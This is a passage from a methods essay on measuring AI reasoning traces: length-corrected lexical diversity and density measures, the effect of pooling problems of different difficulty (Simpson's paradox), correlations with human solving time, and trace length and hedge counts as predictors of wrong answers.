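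MATTR also gives less weight to words near the ends of a text, because they fall inside fewer windows. *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (Bestgen, 2025) illustrates this with a text of five words, four of them identical. With a window of three words, MATTR is 0.44 if the different word comes first or last and 0.67 if it is in the middle. The effect is small when the text is much longer than the window.

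**MTLD**, the measure of textual lexical diversity, fixes the ratio and measures how much text it takes to reach it:

1. Read from the start of the text, updating the type-token ratio after each word.
2. When the ratio falls below 0.72, count one complete segment and start again from the next word. In the usual version, a segment has at least ten words.
3. If the text ends partway through a segment, count a fraction, equal to (1 − the current ratio) / (1 − 0.72).
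4. Divide the number of words in the text by the number of segments.
5. Do the same from the end of the text to the start, and average the two results.

Suppose a 340-word trace has four complete segments and a remainder with a ratio of 0.86. The remainder counts as 0.14/0.28, or half a segment, so the forward result is 340/4.5, or 75.6. If the backward pass gives 4.25 segments, its result is 80, and the MTLD is the average of the two, 77.8. This means the trace runs for about 78 words before repetition lowers the ratio to 0.72. MTLD is unstable on short texts, and *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of software that imitates patients with depression, applies it only to conversations with at least 100 tokens from the patient.

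**HD-D** is based on random samples. It is the type-token ratio one would expect, on average, after drawing a fixed number of words from the text at random without putting any back. The usual number is 42. Nobody has to draw the samples, because probability theory gives the answer directly. If a word occurs $f$ times in a text of $N$ words, the chance that a sample of $s$ words contains it at least once is

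$$1 - \binom{N-f}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

HD-D is the sum of these chances over all the different words, divided by $s$. In the ten-word trace, four words occur once and three occur twice. In a sample of five, a word that occurs once has a 0.5 chance of being included, and a word that occurs twice has a 0.778 chance. The total is 4.33, so HD-D is 0.87. MATTR with a window of five was 1 because no window contained a repeated word, whereas HD-D takes repetitions into account wherever they occur.

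A model that returns to the same calculation 500 words later in a reasoning trace, as DeepSeek-R1 often does, will repeat much of its vocabulary. HD-D can detect that repetition where a 50-word MATTR can't, but HD-D ignores word order.

### Which of them resist length

McCarthy and Jarvis introduced MTLD and in 2010 compared it with five other measures, including the type-token ratio and HD-D. They concluded that MTLD was the only one that did not vary with text length. They still recommended using several measures together, because MTLD, HD-D and an older index called Maas seemed to capture different information.

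In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (2024), Bestgen disputes the usual test of whether a lexical diversity measure depends on text length. Researchers typically cut a text into halves, thirds and quarters, then compare the average score of the pieces with that of the whole. But if an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction, the repetition appears in the whole essay but in neither half. A measure that responds to distant repetition will correctly give different scores and therefore fail the test.

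Bestgen's preferred test splits a text into shorter samples that each span the whole text. To get samples a quarter as long, it randomly assigns one word from each group of four consecutive words to each of four samples. On 188 shorter and 223 longer essays by learners of English, HD-D barely changed with length. MATTR and MTLD also changed little, while the type-token ratio and Guiraud's index changed a great deal.

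Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, which studied spoken responses by language learners. They found that D, a close relative of HD-D, was unreliable across text lengths, but they found support for tuned versions of MATTR and MTLD.

This disagreement is partly about what it means to shorten a text. Bestgen's samples show convincingly that HD-D has no built-in bias from length. But a 600-word trace is not a 2,000-word trace with words removed at random. It might cover fewer cases or skip a final check, and either could change its vocabulary. The resulting difference in HD-D would be real, but it might have nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning.

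All three measures also depend on their settings. When Bestgen varied the window, sample size or threshold, the order of some texts by variety changed. On the shorter essays, the correlation between MTLD and human ratings of quality ranged from 0.24 to 0.32 as the threshold varied between 0.66 and 0.75. Bestgen recommends HD-D for a text as a whole and suggests computing it at several sample sizes. For reasoning traces, it makes sense to report MATTR as well and to distrust any difference that appears at only one setting.

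Measured vocabulary variety also depends on how a word is defined. Bestgen counted "be", "is" and "was" as three different words, whereas other researchers would count them as one. In a mathematical trace, every new number may count as a new word, so a model that works through more numerical examples will appear to have a richer vocabulary.

### Lexical density

Lexical density has two common definitions. The linguist Jean Ure divided the number of content words by the total number of words, and most software uses some version of this ratio. Michael Halliday, another linguist, divided the number of content words by the number of clauses. Take this invented sentence:

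> The car leaves the station after the train, so it reaches the city at night.

It has 15 words, seven of which carry content: "car", "leaves", "station", "train", "reaches", "city" and "night". Ure's density is 7/15, or 0.47. The sentence has two clauses, so Halliday's is 3.5. Now delete the function words, which are the ones that mainly serve the grammar:

> Car leaves station train, reaches city night.

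Ure's density is now 1, the highest possible value, while Halliday's is still 3.5. The reader can no longer tell whether the car left before or after the train. The type-token ratio has also risen, from 0.80 to 1, because "the" was the only repeated word.

Models do sometimes drop articles, as in the gpt-oss-120b trace for the apple problem, which includes "Sum = 990. Find max." When a model starts doing this, the lexical density of its text rises by Ure's definition, even if it follows the same steps. Unlike the type-token ratio, lexical density does not automatically fall as a text gets longer, because content words and total words can grow in proportion.

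It can be hard to decide which words carry content. *An investigation into language complexity of World-of-Warcraft game-external texts* (2015) mentions disagreement over whether some adverbs should count, and notes that "turn up" could be treated as a content word plus a function word. Such choices do little harm if the same rules apply to every text.

Reasoning traces create a more serious difficulty. Software finds content words with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. Developers usually train taggers on ordinary prose, but a trace may contain a line like this:

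> So x = 3y and y = 4, hence x = 12.

Splitting the example at the spaces gives 12 items. If the tagger labels every "x", "3y" and "y" as a noun, there are four content words and the density is 4/12, or 0.33. Removing the equals signs and plain numbers raises it to 4/7, or 0.57. Removing all the mathematics leaves only "so", "and" and "hence", and if "hence" counts as a function word, the density is 0. If a model switched from describing its calculations in words to writing equations, the measured density of its text could therefore rise or fall depending on the software.

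Code causes similar problems because words such as "for" and "return" look like English but work as commands. A variable name like "total_count" might count as one word or two. Chinese has no spaces between words, so if a trace switches into Chinese, a program that splits text at spaces may treat a whole clause as one word. An English tagger also can't label that clause reliably.

A sensible fix is to compute lexical density on the prose alone, excluding equations and code, and report how much of the trace was left out. Text in another language needs a tagger for that language. Checking a few hundred labels by hand will show whether the tagger is accurate enough. The sample should include traces from both sides of the comparison, because errors may be more common on one side.

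### A comparison with students thinking aloud

Length and vocabulary variety can move in different directions even when the measure of variety is corrected for length. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, the February 2026 comparison, used 630 steps from recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems. At each step, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the student's previous remark and told it to produce the next one as a novice would. In a second condition, they also gave it the problem and other context.

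The model's longer remarks had a slightly less varied vocabulary even by MATTR, especially with the extra context. When a student said only "Two atoms", the model responded with a multi-step solution. Someone who took both length and varied vocabulary as signs of good reasoning would draw opposite conclusions from the two statistics.

The difference in length is easy to believe, but the difference in MATTR is less certain. A two-word remark is far shorter than the usual window of 50 or 100 words, so researchers have to choose a tiny window, leave such remarks out, or fall back on the plain type-token ratio, which tends to be higher for short texts. The methods section gives no window size. The students' slightly higher scores could therefore be partly an effect of length, which MATTR is supposed to remove. The study is also weak evidence about reasoning models, since GPT-4.1 is not one and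 was imitating a beginner.

### What to record

Two people can apply the same named measure to the same traces and get different results. Studies of language learning usually set the MATTR window at 50 words, but two R packages default to 100, according to the manual pages koRpus' *MATTR* and quanteda.textstats' *compute_mattr* (2024). Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, suggests a window of 100 words or less for detecting repetition and a larger one for estimating a writer's vocabulary size. Covington also asks researchers to report the exact version and date of the program.

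For reasoning traces, the record has to cover how the text was produced as well as how someone counted it. An adequate entry, invented here, might read:

> We analysed full reasoning traces, without final answers, from five runs on each of 200 fixed tasks on 3 March. The exact model version and effort setting are attached. Twelve of the 1,000 runs reached the 32,000-token limit, and we kept them. We removed equations and code (18% of characters), converted the text to lower case, split it at spaces and punctuation, and counted "is" and "was" as different words. We report median words per trace, MATTR with windows of 50, 100 and 200 words, HD-D with samples of 42 and 200 words, and lexical density as content words divided by all words. We left the 31 traces under 200 words out of MATTR and HD-D. We also list the names and versions of the tokenizer, tagger and counting program, and attach the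 script.

If the provider shows only summaries, the first line should include this fact and the number of billed tokens. The original text is also worth keeping wherever privacy and the provider's terms allow, so that a later reader who disagrees with the choice of window or the treatment of equations can redo the count.

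## Separating hard problems from long attempts

Reasoning models usually write longer traces on harder problems, and they also get harder problems wrong more often. In a collection of traces from mixed problems, wrong answers therefore tend to have longer traces, even if longer attempts at any given problem are more often correct. Measuring how an attempt's length relates to its quality requires controlling for the problem.

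### How pooled data can reverse a comparison

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and ten at a hard one, with these invented results:

| Problem | Right attempts | Their average length | Wrong attempts | Their average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 1,100 tokens | 2 | 900 tokens |
| Hard | 2 | 4,400 tokens | 8 | 3,600 tokens |
| Both pooled | 10 | 1,760 tokens | 10 | 3,060 tokens |

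On each problem, the right attempts are 22% longer than the wrong ones. In the pooled data, the wrong attempts are 74% longer than the right ones. There is no mistake in the arithmetic:

$$\text{Right: } \frac{8 \times 1{,}100 + 2 \times 4{,}400}{10} = 1{,}760 \qquad \text{Wrong: } \frac{2 \times 900 + 8 \times 3{,}600}{10} = 3{,}060$$

Eight of the ten right attempts are on the easy problem, where traces are short whether or not the attempt succeeds, and eight of the ten wrong attempts are on the hard problem, where traces are long. The pooled averages therefore mostly compare the two problems. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

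The pooled figure is still useful to someone who sees a single trace and knows nothing about the problem. They can reasonably treat great length as a warning, because a long trace probably came from the hard problem. But someone choosing the best of ten attempts at one problem would pick a short trace by this rule, which is the worse choice on both problems here.

Pooling can also mislead without reversing anything. It can exaggerate a real difference between right and wrong attempts, or hide one almost completely.

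### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The simplest fix is to compare the lengths of right and wrong attempts separately for each problem, then average the results over problems. Ratios work better than differences. In the example, the difference is 200 tokens on the easy problem and 800 on the hard one, so an average of the differences would mostly reflect the hard problem. The ratio is 1.22 on both.

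With hundreds of problems and uneven numbers of attempts, researchers usually fit a regression that gives each problem its own baseline:

$$\log(\text{length}_{ij}) = \gamma_i + \beta\, c_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the problem and $j$ is the attempt. The baseline for problem $i$ is $\gamma_i$, $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. The slope $\beta$ measures the difference in log length between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. If every attempt in the example had the average length of its group, $\beta$ would be about 0.20, so right attempts would be $e^{0.20}$, or about 1.22, times as long as wrong ones.

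Dividing each trace's length by the average length of all attempts at its problem, then pooling the results, understates the difference between right and wrong attempts. In the example, right attempts appear only 14% longer, when the true figure is 22%. The easy problem's average comes mostly from right attempts and the hard problem's mostly from wrong ones, so dividing by these averages removes part of the difference. The regression avoids this because it estimates the baselines and the slope together.

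Either method needs several attempts at each problem, with at least one right and one wrong answer among them. Problems that the model always solves or always fails contribute nothing to the slope, and they can make up much of a benchmark. Marjanović and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on multiplication, using 40 pairs of numbers at each size and six traces per pair. The model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, however long the trace, and almost always failed above 12 digits. Trace length was related to accuracy only for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. A within-problem result therefore describes problems of middling difficulty for one model, and an update may change which problems those are.

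### Trace length and human thinking time

All of this assumes that harder problems lead to longer traces. Researchers have tested this by measuring difficulty as the time people need to solve a problem.

The best-known study of this kind is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025 by a group led by MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko. The group compared human response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces on seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, two kinds of formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and ARC, a set of puzzles about transforming colored grids. They counted tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort the problem takes, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

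In a series of posts about the study, its lead author, de Varda (2025), reported that trace length and human time had an average correlation of 0.57 within a single task. The correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers pooled the problems from all seven tasks, and it was 0.97 for the seven task averages.

The rise from 0.57 to 0.92 is another effect of pooling. Arithmetic took people little time and the model few tokens, while ARC took people a long time and the model many tokens. When the tasks are pooled, these large differences dominate, and the correlation looks very strong even if length orders the problems within each task only moderately well. The figure of 0.97 comes from just seven points. For judging whether one debugging job was harder than another, the relevant number is 0.57, which is itself an average. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a related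 study of content moderation, reports correlations for individual tasks from 0.34 to 0.89. Squaring these shows that one quantity can account for between 12% and 79% of the variation in the other.

Question length can also produce a correlation. A long question takes people longer to read, and a model may write more about it simply because it has more details to restate. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controls for this in tasks that require choosing the explanation that best fits some facts. Question length correlated at 0.669 with the time people took, so the researchers removed the part of human time that question length predicts, did the same for the model's token count, and correlated what was left. The relation was still highly significant for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This check takes little effort and would be worth making on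 almost any set of real tasks, where a difficult request often comes with a long description.

Wang reanalyzed the group's public data on the colored-grid puzzles and found the weakest relation of this kind, with correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 between trace length and human time. For DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, the correlation between output length and human time was −0.05. So reasoning models seem to respond to something that makes these puzzles slow for people, but ranking the puzzles by trace length would put many pairs in the wrong order.

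### What the critics dispute

The PNAS paper drew three critical letters, and its authors replied to each. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, review the exchange and add tests of their own. (This is Tianhong Wang, a different researcher from the one who reanalyzed the puzzles.)

Dujmović objected that people and models can behave alike without working alike, just as a bird and a car both take longer on longer journeys but move in different ways. De Varda's group replied that it was describing a similarity in how much effort problems take, which deserves an explanation even if people and models reach their answers by different steps.

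In a letter, Hu questioned whether a trace records the model's computation at all, since the text might mainly steer the words that come next. The authors replied that a trace's length can track how long people spend thinking even if the trace isn't a faithful record. They compared traces to people's spoken accounts of their own thinking, which are imperfect but still useful. Their reply is fair, because a correlation between tokens and seconds doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

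The third letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), is the most relevant to trace length. It examines 12 addition problems from the study's data. People took longer to add two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but gpt-oss-120b wrote about the same number of tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models may simply reproduce a pattern in their training data, where harder problems came with longer worked solutions.

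Hu and Wang checked the arithmetic claim on a larger set of 168 problems. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, problems with two and three numbers, and one-digit with two-digit numbers, with problems written in digits and in words. Across two sizes of gpt-oss and three effort settings, the models used more tokens on average for the harder kind of problem in 47 of the 48 comparisons. People found carrying harder in digits but not reliably harder in words, and the larger model showed the same asymmetry.

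The score of 47 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it seems. The effort setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, so the three settings nearly repeat the same 16 comparisons. The score also counts only the direction of each difference, however small. Vankov and colleagues could therefore be right that two-digit sums hardly lengthen the trace, and Hu and Wang could also be right that harder arithmetic lengthens it slightly and fairly consistently.

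A person can judge a claim about shrinking traces without settling whether models reason as people do. They only need to know whether length follows difficulty for the model in question. On familiar tasks it does, at least loosely, but the relation depends on training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces still wrote at length, but the average correlation between their trace lengths and human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

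### Mazes unlike the training mazes

The evidence from human times has a weakness that is hard to avoid. Arithmetic and logic problems are common in training data, so a model might write short traces for easy ones because it has seen many short solutions to similar problems. To distinguish this from a real response to difficulty, researchers need to know exactly what the model trained on.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch solely to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The training traces listed every step of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. The number of steps A\* needs is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty, but only for that algorithm. After training on 500,000 mazes from a single generator, the model solved 80% of new mazes from the same generator.

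On those new mazes, the length of the model's traces clearly followed the length of the real A\* search. On mazes from other generators the relation was loose, and for at least two types it disappeared. The researchers also included 100 grids with no walls as the simplest possible problems. The model found a valid path in only five of them, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit.

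Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data and has little to do with the problem's difficulty. That conclusion is too strong for large reasoning models. The maze model learned by copying traces, whereas models like DeepSeek-R1 also learn from rewards for right answers, and their training covers far more kinds of problem. A model that solves only 5% of empty grids has also broken down, and the length of its output may reflect the breakdown more than any estimate of difficulty. The researchers show the relation in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to judge how loose it is.

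Trace length can match difficulty well on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones, where a long trace may only mean that the problem was new to the model. Large models can also write long traces for easy material. Marjanović and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on sentences designed to trip up readers and on simple control sentences, and the model wrote long traces even for the controls. Judging difficulty by trace length would have made those simple sentences seem hard.

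### Right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle

Wang compared people and models using a separate baseline for each problem, and the results show how much pooling problems can distort length comparisons. On the colored-grid puzzles, the typical wrong trace was about 2.2 times as long as the typical right one in the raw data, but only about 26% longer with a baseline for each puzzle. Most of the raw gap probably came from hard puzzles, on which the models wrote long traces and mostly failed.

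In the pooled data, people's failed attempts were only about 8% shorter than their successful ones. On the same puzzle, however, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones. Pooling hid most of this difference because easier puzzles took less time. Wang estimates that a puzzle everybody solves takes about 42% less time than one nobody solves.

| Right attempts compared with wrong ones | People | Reasoning models |
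|---|---|---|
| All puzzles pooled | 8% longer | 54% shorter |
| Same puzzle | 27% longer | 21% shorter |

Part of the human pattern seems to come from people giving up early, and so failing quickly. In Wang's data, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest. When Wang allowed for the number of changes, the estimated difference between successful and failed attempts fell by about half. The models rarely seem to give up early, and their failed traces run long, with some differences in wording. A manager who has learned from experience that quick work is careless should not expect the same of a model.

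The test of intuitive reasoning gave similar results, with right model traces about 28% shorter than wrong ones on the same item. The relational reasoning problems, known as Cortes, gave conflicting results. When Wang analyzed the models alone, their right attempts were about 36% longer than their wrong ones. When Wang analyzed models and people together, the models' right attempts were about 39% shorter, though both analyses used model data from the same 58 problems.

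The sign changes because of the baseline. The joint analysis gives each problem a single baseline for people and models, and because that baseline comes mostly from the much larger human sample, it removes whatever makes a problem slow for people. Any difficulty specific to models stays in the data and makes wrong attempts look longer, as pooling does. The separate analysis is therefore a better guide to the models, but still a weak one, because each model made only five to eight errors on these problems.

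The same issue affects the main comparison on the colored-grid puzzles, though less severely. The gap between the human and model slopes was 0.66 on the logarithmic scale in Wang's joint analysis and about 0.48 in the separate analyses. The direction is the same in both, so the contrast between people and models on these puzzles is fairly secure, though its exact size is uncertain.

A more serious limitation is that each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models. Their success rates differ a good deal, with QwQ-32B solving 20 of 400 puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 solving 61 of 298. Comparing each model with its own baseline would remove a constant difference in wordiness, but a model might still write especially long traces on the kinds of puzzle it is worst at. Wang acknowledges that only repeated attempts by one model can show how its good and bad attempts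 differ.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Don't Overthink It*, using several attempts by the same model at each question. Harder questions drew longer traces, and among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones were more often right. The researchers recommend preferring shorter traces. In data like these, wrong answers are longer both within questions and across them, so pooling exaggerates a real effect. In the invented example, pooling reversed the effect instead, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from the pooled averages alone.

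This finding doesn't mean that shorter attempts are always better. Marjanović and colleagues found that on some problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rises with trace length up to a point and then falls. On such a problem, shorter attempts are right more often if most attempts are past the peak, and less often if most fall short of it. A single slope can miss the peak because the rise and fall can cancel, leaving a slope near zero. Sorting the attempts at each problem into a few groups by length and comparing the share of right answers in each would reveal the peak.

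Comparing long and short attempts at the same problem does not show that the extra text made the long attempts worse. A model may write a long trace because its first approach failed and it is still searching for an answer. In that case, the failed approach caused the length, and cutting the trace short would only end the search.

### What length can show about difficulty

If a reasoning model writes far more about one familiar problem than about another, the longer trace is moderate evidence that its problem was harder, and better evidence that it required more steps. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, 2025) studied tasks that a simple machine could solve by reading symbols one at a time and switching between a fixed set of states. The trace length at which models did best increased with the number of steps the machine had to take, but not with the number of states it had. A long calculation therefore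 needs a long trace, but a problem can also be hard because its solution is a short step that few people would think of, and trace length may reveal little about that kind of difficulty.

Token counts are also a poor unit of difficulty. If they were a good one, a question that combined two unrelated problems should take about as many tokens as the two problems take separately. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports a test of this with 250 pairs of mathematics problems. Most of the ten models wrote more on harder variants of a task, but all ten failed the test with combined questions. A 4,000-token trace may well come from a harder problem than a 2,000-token trace, but the counts don't show that the problem is twice as hard.

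A shift from hard debugging to small edits could account for the users' whole drop from 2,000 words to 600. Suppose edits take the model 400 words on average and debugging takes 2,400, both before and after the supposed decline. If 80% of the tasks are debugging, the mean trace has 2,000 words:

$$0.8 \times 2{,}400 + 0.2 \times 400 = 2{,}000$$

If debugging later falls to 10% of the tasks, the mean is 600:

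$$0.1 \times 2{,}400 + 0.9 \times 400 = 600$$

Sorting the logs into edits and debugging would reveal this cause, but difficulty can still vary within each category, since one debugging job may be ten times as hard as another. Running a fixed set of tasks several times on both the old and the new version avoids this problem and gives a ratio of lengths for each task. In the regression, $c_{ij}$ would then be 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. A typical ratio near 1 would mean that the users' tasks had changed, while one near 0.3 would mean that the model, or something in how the company runs it, had changed.

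## Testing length and word counts as signs of a wrong answer

If the users rerun a fixed set of tasks and find that the model writes less, they still don't know whether its answers got worse. A short trace, or one full of hedges, is a warning only if such traces end in wrong answers more often. Trace length often separates right answers from wrong ones, but how well it does so depends heavily on the task. Counts of words that express doubt also seem to separate them, mostly because long traces contain more of almost every word.

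### The test in five steps

1. Decide what counts as a right answer, and what to do with answers the model never finished, before looking at the statistic.
2. State in advance which values should point to a wrong answer, then compute the AUROC. Anyone who picks the direction afterwards can turn a score of 0.28 into 0.72.
3. Compute the AUROC of length alone on the same answers. A hedge count that scores 0.80 is no discovery if length scores 0.85.
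4. Remove the part of the statistic that length predicts, and compute the AUROC of what remains. This is the length-adjusted score.
5. Apply the statistic, with the same word list and cutoff, to a benchmark that played no part in choosing them.

Asaad Althoubi carried out most of this test in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using 74,944 graded attempts at 1,171 problems. The attempts came from two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, two Olmo-3 reasoning models, and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Each of the eight set-ups tried every problem eight times. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Althoubi therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling whole problems.

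### Graders that favor short answers

Some automatic graders compare the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer. ROUGE-L is a common score of this kind. If the reference is "Canberra", the one-word answer "Canberra" scores 1, but a correct 12-word sentence that contains the name scores only 2/13, or about 0.15, because most of its words are not in the reference. A grader that requires a score of 0.3 would mark the sentence wrong.

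Grading errors can make length look informative when it isn't. In an invented example, four right answers have 10, 40, 50 and 80 words, and four wrong ones have 20, 30, 60 and 70. The right answer is shorter in 8 of the 16 right-wrong pairs, so ranking shorter answers higher gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks the 80-word answer wrong because of its extra words, three answers are marked right and five wrong. The answer marked right is now shorter in 11 of the 15 pairs, which raises the AUROC to 0.73.

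Althoubi cites Santilli and colleagues (2025), who found this effect in real data. Token count did about as well as other measures of confidence when the grader counted overlapping words, but ranked last when the grader was insensitive to length.

Althoubi used exact matching instead, which checks only the final number or option letter. This removes most of the problem, but length can still affect the grade. Gemma-3-12B sometimes answered multiple-choice questions with a computed value instead of a letter. The grader couldn't match 7% of its responses on one science benchmark to any option and counted them as wrong. Unmatched responses tended to be longer.

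The other way is the token limit, which matters more for reasoning models. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the smaller Olmo-3 model got 29.2% of its attempts wrong, and in 9.0% of all attempts the grader found no answer. So almost a third of the errors were missing answers, most of them probably because the model reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Length predicts these errors very well, but only because the limit causes them. It makes sense to report the AUROC both with and without unfinished runs.

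### Whether reasoning training makes length informative

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with four reasoning models from the same family. They used ten sets of 1,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. Ranking shorter responses as more likely to be right gave an average AUROC of 0.573 for the ordinary model and averages from 0.679 to 0.756 for the reasoning models. They concluded that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy.

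In the same test, length did slightly better than prompting the reasoning models to rate their confidence, which gave averages from 0.661 to 0.710. The two scores also contained partly different information. Across three prompts, putting them on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons.

The researchers stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which weakens the main results. If the reasoning models hit that limit more often than the ordinary one, unfinished answers could account for some of the difference. But the gap was only a little smaller in a later experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, where the ordinary model scored 0.595 and two of the reasoning models scored 0.728 and 0.693.

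Althoubi got a different result on MATH-500, a set of 500 open-ended mathematics problems. Length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for set-ups with reasoning and 0.878 for those without. Gemma-3-27B had the highest score, 0.929. Turning on reasoning in two Qwen3 models raised their scores only slightly, from 0.838 to 0.868 for the smaller model and from 0.854 to 0.865 for the larger one. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and correctness, and recorded that the prediction failed.

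| Questions | AUROC of length without reasoning | AUROC of length with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Devic and colleagues: average of ten sets | 0.573 | 0.679–0.756 |
| Devic and colleagues: TriviaQA, open-ended trivia | 0.608 | 0.751–0.851 |
| Althoubi: MATH-500, open-ended mathematics | 0.838–0.929 | 0.857–0.897 |

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Across all eight set-ups, length scored from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. According to Althoubi, response lengths vary little on multiple-choice and knowledge questions, but vary widely and follow difficulty in open-ended mathematics.

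Multiple choice also limits how well any such score can do, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. If its accuracy is $a$, then

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The first term covers right answers that the model reached without guessing, which a perfect score would rank above every wrong answer. The second covers correct guesses, which are indistinguishable from wrong guesses and so rank above them only half the time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386. This gives a $K$ of 0.181 and a highest possible AUROC of 0.735, so an AUROC of 0.65 there would be much closer to the maximum than if the maximum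 were 1.

Guessing can't explain the whole gap between formats. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the highest possible AUROC was at least 0.98 for every set-up, but the AUROC for length never exceeded 0.798.

Althoubi is right that length can be informative without reasoning training, but answer format alone doesn't explain the difference. All of Althoubi's open-ended problems are mathematics, so format and subject change together. On TriviaQA, which is open-ended but isn't mathematics, the reasoning models scored much higher than the ordinary one. But when Devic and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for five guesses before the final answer, the ordinary model's score rose from 0.608 to 0.759, within the reasoning models' range of 0.723 to 0.815.

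These results fit a simpler explanation, that length helps identify wrong answers whenever a model can write more on questions that are hard for it. Nearly any model can do so in mathematics, where harder problems usually need more steps. On a trivia question, an ordinary model writes a sentence or two whether or not it can answer correctly, unless reasoning training or the prompt makes it consider alternatives.

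These AUROCs are also computed over easy and hard problems together, and much of length's predictive power probably comes from separating the two. Devic and colleagues tried to rule this out by sorting 10,000 mathematics problems into difficulty levels with the help of GPT-4o. Length still predicted wrong answers better than chance within each level, but problems in the same level can differ a lot in difficulty.

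Althoubi tested whether such scores help to choose among eight attempts at the same problem, which is closer to practical use. The usual method is to take the most common answer. Althoubi weighted the votes by length, hedges and several other signals, in 280 combinations of method, benchmark and set-up. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weights changed the result only 1.5% of the time, and when they did, the new answer was right in 56.3% of cases. So length can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still be nearly useless for weighting a vote. Althoubi tested only weighted votes, so choosing a short attempt, as Hassid and colleagues recommend, may still help.

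### Trying the score on other questions

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH and about 9% of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

For every additional 1,000 words, accuracy on Omni-MATH fell by 6.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 points for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, length had no clear relation to accuracy. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues suggest that length predicts errors only on questions within a model's demonstrated abilities. This is plausible, because a model might write at length on nearly every question that is too hard for it. But each model got fewer than 200 of the exam questions right, so a modest relation would have been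 hard to detect. The pattern might also differ for a stronger model, which could solve most of the exam and show the same decline there as these two did on Omni-MATH.

Althoubi measured the loss more directly. In six of the eight set-ups, length lost more of its AUROC between MATH-500 and the four other benchmarks combined than any other signal did. Althoubi calls length the least portable of these signals. But about three quarters of the problems in those four benchmarks are multiple choice, where length does worse anyway, so the drop may again be mostly an effect of format.

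A fixed length cutoff transfers across benchmarks even less well than a ranking. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on averaged 4,896 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 16,058 on AIME. A rule that flags every trace above 10,000 tokens would probably flag few MMLU-Pro traces and most AIME traces, although the model got 72% of its AIME attempts right.

Predicted probabilities have the same weakness. Althoubi fitted a six-signal score on the Gemma-3 models and applied it to the Olmo-3 models. The score still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.837, but its probabilities were off by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. Users who set a threshold for flagging suspicious traces will therefore need to reset it whenever they change the model or type of task.

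### Hedge counts after removing length

Althoubi also counted hedging expressions, including "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", in Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on MATH-500. Ranking traces with fewer hedges as more likely to be right gave an AUROC of 0.807. Length alone gave 0.868 for the same model and problems, and the hedge count's AUROC fell to 0.474 after adjustment for length.

The adjustment uses ranks, so a few enormous traces can't dominate it. Rank the traces by length and by number of hedges, fit a straight line that predicts the second rank from the first, and subtract the prediction. If $h_i$ is the number of hedges in trace $i$, $w_i$ is its length and $R$ stands for rank, the adjusted score is

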